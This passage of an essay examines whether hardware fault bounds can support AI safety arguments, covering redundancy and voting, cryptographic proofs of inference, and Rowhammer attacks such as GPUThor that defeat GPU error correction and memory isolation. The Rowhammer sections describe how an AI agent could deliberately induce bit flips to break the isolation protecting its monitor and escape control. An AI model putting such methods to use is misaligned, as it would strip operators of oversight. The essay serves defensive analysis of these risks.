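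Independence is easier to justify for physical faults. Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume independence if the processors have separate cases and power supplies, are electrically isolated and have enough shielding. They add that nobody can prove or test this assumption, and they don't extend it to hardware design errors. Voting between separate chips should therefore work well against a defect like core 59's, but not against one like the Pentium's division error.

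Von Neumann himself called the assumption of a constant error probability unrealistic. He expected the probability to vary with the inputs, over time and between components. ByteDance's measurements support him, since the error rates of its defective GPUs varied enormously.

### Storing data for a billion years

Researchers studying whether AI could lock in a society's values for a very long time have used the same arithmetic. In an online discussion, someone asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data free of errors for a billion years. The reply assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance per day of flipping, a rate for ordinary computer memory, and that a machine resets every copy to the majority value once a day.

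With one copy, a given bit has a 0.4% chance of never flipping. With three copies, a given bit is almost certain to survive, but about two million of the eight thousand trillion bits in a petabyte would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error.

The reply then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole site, such as an earthquake. If five sites each hold the data, each has a 0.1% chance of losing it on any day, and people replace a lost copy within a day, the chance that at least one site always has the data is about 99.96%. This takes 25 times the original storage, which would be expensive for everything a civilisation stores but cheap for a few crucial files.

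The estimate shows how little redundancy is needed against independent faults, but it also assumes that voting errors are negligible and that a functioning civilisation keeps replacing the hardware. To keep the risk from shared causes below 1%, events that destroy or corrupt all the copies would have to occur less than once in 100 billion years. A war or a bug in the daily repair program seems far more likely than that. The 99.96% is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the data would survive bit flips and local accidents, but not of its overall chance of survival.

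### Why testing can't confirm very low rates

Engineers who can't be sure that faults are independent could measure the failure rate of the whole system instead, but this takes impractically long when the required rate is very low. Butler and Finelli calculated the time needed for a flight computer that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so observing one failure would take over a million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

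They also considered the common practice of fixing bugs as tests reveal them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first bugs. If this trend continued, the program would become reliable enough once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Today's computer fleets weaken the argument that very low fault rates can't be measured, at least for single chips. A company with a million processors accumulates ten billion processor-hours in about 14 months, so it can measure rates that seemed out of reach in 1993. But it can count only the errors that some check detects, and it learns little about how often three voting processors fail together unless it runs them in groups of three.

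Butler and Finelli show how misleading such a test could be. If each processor fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, errors would outvote the correct result in a group of three about three times in ten billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes two processors fail together once in ten million hours, a group tested for 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that failures were independent and underestimate the risk about 300-fold.

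### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very low failure rates therefore have to be calculated, and the calculation may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) analyses this problem for risks such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. The probability in a risk report applies only if the report's argument is sound, so the reader also has to allow for a flawed argument, just as the formula for P(harm) allows for faulty hardware. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

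One in a thousand isn't a harsh estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

By the same reasoning, extra copies reduce the risk less than calculated. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that faults are not independent, as the calculation above assumes, and that in this case one fault in a thousand is shared, which makes the failure chance 63%. This possibility adds about 0.06 percentage points to the risk, raising the total from 0.3% to 0.36% with three copies and from 0.000001% to 0.06% with five. Moving from three copies to five therefore reduces the calculated risk 300,000-fold but the overall risk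 only about sixfold.

A fault bound can replace the assumption of correct hardware quite well when a safety argument needs a failure chance of around one in a thousand. The bound is much less convincing when the argument needs one in a billion, and no calculation about hardware could justify the 10^-100 that Yudkowsky asked for.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already extremely low, uncertainty about the argument behind it suggests that the true risk is higher, not lower, because almost any other value would be higher. They also argue that people can still be confident that a risk is small even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. For hardware, one way to get a second argument is to check the machine's results instead of estimating how often they are wrong.

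### Running the calculation again

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. There is usually no such shortcut for checking a language model's answer, so the obvious check is to run the model again on another machine and compare. If the answers differ, a third machine is needed to tell which is right. An error goes undetected only if both machines make the same mistake, which is very unlikely for random faults.

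Rounding can make working machines produce different results, but not if they have the same type of GPU and run the same programs with a fixed order of additions. A checker then only has to run the model once and look for any difference, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that such programs add about 20% overhead in matrix multiplication. However, two GPUs of the same type share any design errors, so this check can miss them.

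Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, solved this problem by using software to reproduce one GPU's arithmetic, including its rounding, on a different type of GPU. The original GPU still runs the model at full speed. The results match bit for bit if the checker has the right information about the original run and the software avoids certain operations whose order can vary. Cankaya demonstrated this on several Nvidia GPUs. Using a second chip from another manufacturer would make this a stronger test for shared design errors.

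Checking every answer this way at least doubles the computation. Checking one answer in a hundred adds little computation and would soon expose a GPU that errs often, but it would miss 99% of isolated errors. Checking also slows down an agent that acts in the world if the agent waits for the second result before acting. If it doesn't wait, the check may reveal an error only after the error has done harm.

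### Proving that a model ran as specified

Cryptographers have developed another kind of check, in which the machine that runs the model also produces a proof that it did so correctly. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The proof for each answer shows that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input. A wrong answer has almost no chance of passing the check, whether it comes from a bit flip, a defective core or a dishonest operator.

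These proofs were extremely slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a seven-billion-parameter language model and found that a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds for each step, but its proof reveals the model's intermediate values along just one path through the network. A single wrong value elsewhere could go undetected, so the method is better suited to catching large or repeated errors.

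*Sable* (2026) reports much faster complete proofs. For a model with 32 billion parameters, proving takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. At zkLLM's rate, the same proof would take about 16 minutes. Some of the improvement comes from a faster GPU, and unlike zkLLM, *Sable* doesn't yet keep the weights secret. But its proofs specify how the machine must round every number, so they cover the order of additions and other details that an analysis of the weights file doesn't settle.

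Checking a proof can take longer than repeating the calculation. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a proof for one block of a language model that took 41 seconds to produce and 0.18 seconds to check. Running the block again took 0.09 seconds. This kind of proof is therefore mainly useful to people who lack the weights or a suitable computer.

Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that generating a proof for 512 tokens takes 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and that checking the proof takes less than half a second. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so at this speed developers could prove only a tiny sample of the training steps. A sample might expose a GPU that errs constantly, but probably not one that corrupts a single update.

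The checker also runs on hardware, and a fault there could make it accept a bad proof, but people have to trust a much smaller calculation. A fault in the machine that runs the model or writes the proof will almost always make the check fail, and the operator can then try again. Checking zkLLM's proof takes 2.36 seconds, and a processor that met IBM's target for silent errors would have about a 7 × 10^-11 chance of a silent error in that time. A wrong answer would get through only if the model's machine also erred on that answer and the checker's error turned a rejection into an acceptance.

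A lasting defect in the checker would be more serious. If the circuit that reports the verdict were stuck on "accept", the checker would accept every proof, and nobody would notice while the model was working normally. Operators can guard against this by occasionally giving the checker a proof they know is wrong, and by checking important proofs on several kinds of processor, which is practical when each check takes seconds.

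Even a correct check covers only the calculation between the input and the answer. If a faulty camera supplies the wrong picture, the proof will show only that the model processed that picture correctly. If a bit in the weights flipped before the operator committed to them, every later proof would show only that the machine ran the damaged model correctly.

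## Do fault bounds hold when someone causes the faults?

A fault rate measured in ordinary use is an average over ordinary programs. An attacker runs a program written to make the hardware fail, so the average no longer applies. Suppose a machine has a one in a million chance per year of a harmful fault in ordinary use. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that someone attacks it that year, and such attacks work half the time, then

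P(harmful fault) ≈ 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000501.

The total is about 500 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from how likely an attack is and how often attacks succeed, neither of which can be estimated from records of normal operation. Extra copies also help less than usual, because an attacker who can reach every copy can make them all fail together.

### Flipping bits without writing to them

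A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their charge leak faster. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows by accessing a row often enough between two refreshes. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, a 2026 draft by Berger and Naseredini, compares the effect to noise on a communication line, except that this noise is "actively shaped by an attacker's chosen access patterns".

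The number of accesses needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the later DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power type. Ordinary programs seldom come near these counts, partly because processors keep frequently used data in their caches. A memory chip can therefore run for years without such a flip and still produce thousands in a day under attack.

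### How error correction can go wrong silently

ECC that repairs one flipped bit per word (a protected block of data) and detects two can turn three flips into a wrong value without raising an alarm. The simplest code with these limits stores a single bit as four copies, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

- One flip might give 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the memory restores it.
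- Two flips might give 0011, which is equally close to both valid patterns. The memory reports an error that it can't repair.
- Three flips might give 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the memory "repairs" the last 0 and returns a 1. It reports nothing worse than a routine correction.

Real codes need far fewer extra bits. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from their tests that Nvidia's A6000 GPU protects every 16 bytes of data with one extra byte. They observed one triple error on that card with ECC switched on. The GPU counted it as a corrected error and flipped a fourth bit, as in the third case above.

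### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

GPUHammer, the 2025 attack that broke an image classifier by flipping single bits, was the first to use Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. It produced eight flips in four banks (sections of the memory) of an A6000. The GPUHammer website reports only single-bit flips. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported that Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC).

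A simple calculation supports that advice. If n flips land independently among m words, the expected number of words with two flips is about

n² / (2m).

A gigabyte contains about 67 million 16-byte words. GPUHammer's rate was 16 flips per gigabyte. If flips were placed at random, two would land in the same word about once in roughly half a million gigabytes, and an A6000 has 48 gigabytes.

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues published GPUThor, which hammers the memory much more intensely than GPUHammer. With ECC off, it produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia workstation card. The highest figure is about 23,500 times GPUHammer's. Double errors grow with the square of the number of flips, so that increase means about 550 million times as many double errors, or around 1,000 per gigabyte.

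The factor of 23,500 compares the most vulnerable card, an A5000, with the older result on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 to 2,602 times more flips. Even these smaller ratios imply 20,000 to seven million times more double errors.

They also counted how many double errors the flips would have caused in 16-byte words, so the formula can be compared with real memory. The predictions below use each card's average number of flips per bank.

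| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Double errors predicted in four banks | Double errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5000 | 377,000 | 266 | 306 |
| A6000 | 114,000 | 49 | 53 |
| A4500 | 75,000 | 10 | 15 |
| A4000 | 72,000 | 10 | 13 |

The total was 387, against a prediction of 335, so independence is a fairly good assumption here. Some of the excess may come from banks with more flips than average. A similar formula, n³ / (6m²), predicts about 0.5 triple errors across all four cards. Lin and colleagues found two, both on the A5000, which is too few to test the formula well.

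The advice to use ECC failed because the number of flips rose, even though the reasoning about independence was roughly right. Any redundancy that turns a small probability into a tiny one has this weakness. If an attacker makes single errors 100 times more common, double errors become 10,000 times more common and triple errors a million times more common.

### What happened with ECC switched on

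All the errors in the table come from tests with ECC off. Three of the cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let the researchers turn ECC on, so they could test the attack against working ECC only on their own A6000. On that card they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and the one silent triple error.

The detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU, and Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of action for about 5.5 hours a day. This is a good tradeoff for many safety arguments, since a stopped machine is usually less dangerous than one that computes the wrong thing, but a bad one if the GPU runs the monitor meant to watch an AI agent.

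The GPU also kept running for up to ten milliseconds after it detected an error, and programs could use the corrupted data in that time. So a safety argument can treat every detected error as harmless only if it shows that the machine stops before anything uses the wrong value.

Lin and colleagues found no flips when they tried GPUThor on a card with GDDR6X memory, on one with HBM2 memory, or on several other cards with GDDR6, the type used in the four vulnerable models. The GPUHammer researchers had found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU that also uses HBM. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, Nvidia reported none on GDDR6X or HBM2e.

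These results are encouraging for large AI developers, whose accelerators mostly use HBM, but they are weak evidence that such memory is immune. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte on each of these cards, and they leave open whether the memory is sound or a better attack would flip its bits. Such judgements can change quickly, as happened with the A6000. Hu and colleagues write that the first few flips on that card had led people to conclude that graphics memory was highly resistant.

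Nvidia issued new guidance on 21 August 2026. According to a summary for members by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, the guidance is to keep ECC on, use the hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach, and watch for unusual numbers of memory errors. OSG also warns that ECC does not give complete protection by itself and that a driver update alone won't fix the problem.

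### A program that breaks its own isolation

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that keep programs apart on a GPU, which gave an ordinary program full control of the computer. Hu and colleagues did something similar, and they call the separate address spaces of programs "merely a software abstraction". Switching on ECC would have prevented both attacks, but GPUThor gained the same control on the A6000 with ECC on. With the silent triple error, it worked even when the hardware that limits the GPU's access to main memory was active, although Nvidia states in its guidance that this hardware can block or substantially limit such attacks.

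The seL4 theorem that protects a monitor from an AI agent assumes that the hardware behaves as its model describes. Rowhammer is a sequence of instructions that makes the hardware stop behaving that way, so the program that the theorem is meant to restrain can make that assumption false.

In the formula P(harm) = P(not H) × P(harm | not H), an agent trying to escape would raise the first factor by causing faults on purpose and the second by looking for faults that help it. However, people carried out all the attacks described here, and the search for usable errors on the ECC-protected A6000 took about four days. An operator can remove this route by stopping untrusted programs from running their own code on the GPU.

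### Safe if at most k bits change

Some guarantees depend on the amount of damage instead of its probability, such as a guarantee that a system is safe if at most k bits change. Such a guarantee holds whether the bits change by accident or because of an attack.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that proves guarantees of this kind for small networks. The networks store each parameter as a whole number of four or eight bits, which limits what a flip can do. For example, flipping the sign bit of 85 gives −43, and no flip can produce a number above 127. The attacker may flip up to one, two or four bits of any one parameter. BFAVerifier checks whether the network still gives the right answer for every input in a chosen range, such as all pictures that differ only slightly from a given one.

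Checking every possible change separately takes too long. An eight-bit parameter has 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 possible changes if up to four bits can flip, so a network with 130,000 parameters has about 21 million damaged versions. BFAVerifier deals with many of them together:

1. It replaces one parameter with an interval containing every value that the flips could produce, and calculates a range that must contain each of the network's outputs.
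2. If the right answer scores highest throughout that range, no allowed flip in the parameter can do harm. Otherwise, the tool splits the interval in half and tries again on each part.
3. It passes any parameters it still can't clear to a slower, exact solver. Given enough time, the solver either proves the network safe or finds a flip and an input that make it fail.

In a comparison on eight-bit networks, the interval method took about 15 hours of GPU time, while checking each change separately took 488.

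Zhang and colleagues then checked all the parameters of several networks, with a limit of one hour per test. The results differed greatly between tasks:

| Networks | Tests | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 110,000 and 130,000 parameters | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, 300 neurons each | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

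The aircraft networks satisfied every tested safety property before the flips. With flips allowed, BFAVerifier still cleared an average of at least 98% of their parameters for every property. A random flip would therefore probably have done no harm, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining parameters. Even when a proof fails, an operator can use the tool's list of uncleared parameters to see which ones need extra protection.

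A language model with seven billion parameters is about 50,000 times larger than the largest network in the table, so a similar proof for such a model is unlikely soon.

### What supports the choice of k?

Zhang and colleagues allow changes to only one parameter because, they say, the most common attack tools could typically cause just one bit flip, and causing several would take a long time and probably fail. This limit describes what attackers could do in early 2025. Nothing in the memory prevents changes to more parameters.

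Suppose an operator reloads a model's weights from a clean copy every hour and wants k to cover all the flips in between. On the A6000, GPUHammer found eight flips in about 30 hours, GDDRHammer found about 20 per hour, and GPUThor found about 1,500 per hour. The k the operator needs would have risen from one to 1,500 in little more than a year. These counts overstate the danger to a particular model, since an attacker can't choose where most flips land and ECC repairs nearly all of them. But the increase shows that the strongest attack known so far gives only a lower limit on what k should be.

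ECC doesn't guarantee that damage stays within one parameter either. The 94 detected errors on the A6000 each left between two and 13 wrong bits within 32 bytes, partly because the failed repair flipped more bits. Thirty-two bytes hold 32 eight-bit parameters, so one such error could change several parameters, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Proving the theorem for a larger k takes much more computation. The network with 130,000 parameters has 21 million damaged versions if an attacker can change one parameter, and more than 200 trillion if the attacker can change two. Working with intervals reduces the number of separate checks, but it widens the computed range of possible outputs, which makes a proof less likely to succeed.

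A better basis for k would be hardware that counts the accesses to each row and refreshes its neighbours before any bit can flip. Lin and colleagues recommend defences of this kind. The lowest number of accesses that caused a flip on their four cards was about 12,300, so a designer might set the limit at 1,000. If the counter works and the true threshold is above 1,000, Rowhammer can't flip any bits. The threshold is still measured, and it has fallen over the years, but a large margin is much easier to add to a counter than to a proof about a neural network.

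Watching the number of corrected errors could also limit the damage, because an attack usually causes many single flips before a triple one. An operator could stop the GPU after the first few. Lin and colleagues found that the counter on Nvidia's cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the operator would have to act well before then.

Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly don't require choosing k, because they work however many bits changed. The checker should run on a machine that the attacker can't reach, or the attacker could corrupt its verdict too.

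### Keeping data out of reach

Berger and Naseredini take another approach that needs neither a probability nor a k. In the usual mathematical model of programs, reading or writing one memory location leaves all the others unchanged. Berger and Naseredini change this rule so that each access may also corrupt a limited set of nearby locations, with any probabilities. They keep the usual meaning of the rest of the programming language.

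In the simplest example, a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever. By the usual rules, x stays 1. But if x and y are in neighbouring memory rows and each access to y has a chance p of corrupting x, the probability that x is still uncorrupted after n accesses is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. In another example, a bit flip makes a program run code that it could never reach on a correct machine.

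Berger and Naseredini use the new rules to justify a known defence, leaving empty rows between the data that needs protection. They prove that if the locations a program uses are too far apart for an access to one to disturb another, the program behaves exactly as it would on a machine without Rowhammer, however many steps it runs. This holds even if every access corrupts everything within its reach. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and also showed that the separation prevents Rowhammer from creating new leaks of secret information.

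The protection requires extra memory. If rows in use must be at least three apart, two of every three stay empty, and a model with seven gigabytes of weights takes up 21. The theorem also covers only a single sequential program. It would have to be extended to concurrent programs to cover an agent and a monitor that run at the same time.

In the model, the chance of a flip depends only on the current access and memory contents, so the model leaves out the way repeated accesses gradually drain a cell. This omission probably makes little difference to the theorem, because the proof relies only on flips staying within reach of an access.

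Safety therefore depends mostly on how far a disturbance can reach. Researchers estimate this distance by experiment, and attackers have extended it before. An attack called Half-Double flipped bits beyond the immediately neighbouring rows. Still, the disturbance weakens quickly with distance, so a few more empty rows probably add more safety than a slightly larger k.

Software also needs a correct map of which rows are physically adjacent. Hu and colleagues found that on the A6000, the two rows physically next to a vulnerable row could be up to seven places away from it in address order. A program that left two rows empty in address order might therefore have left no physical gap in the chip.
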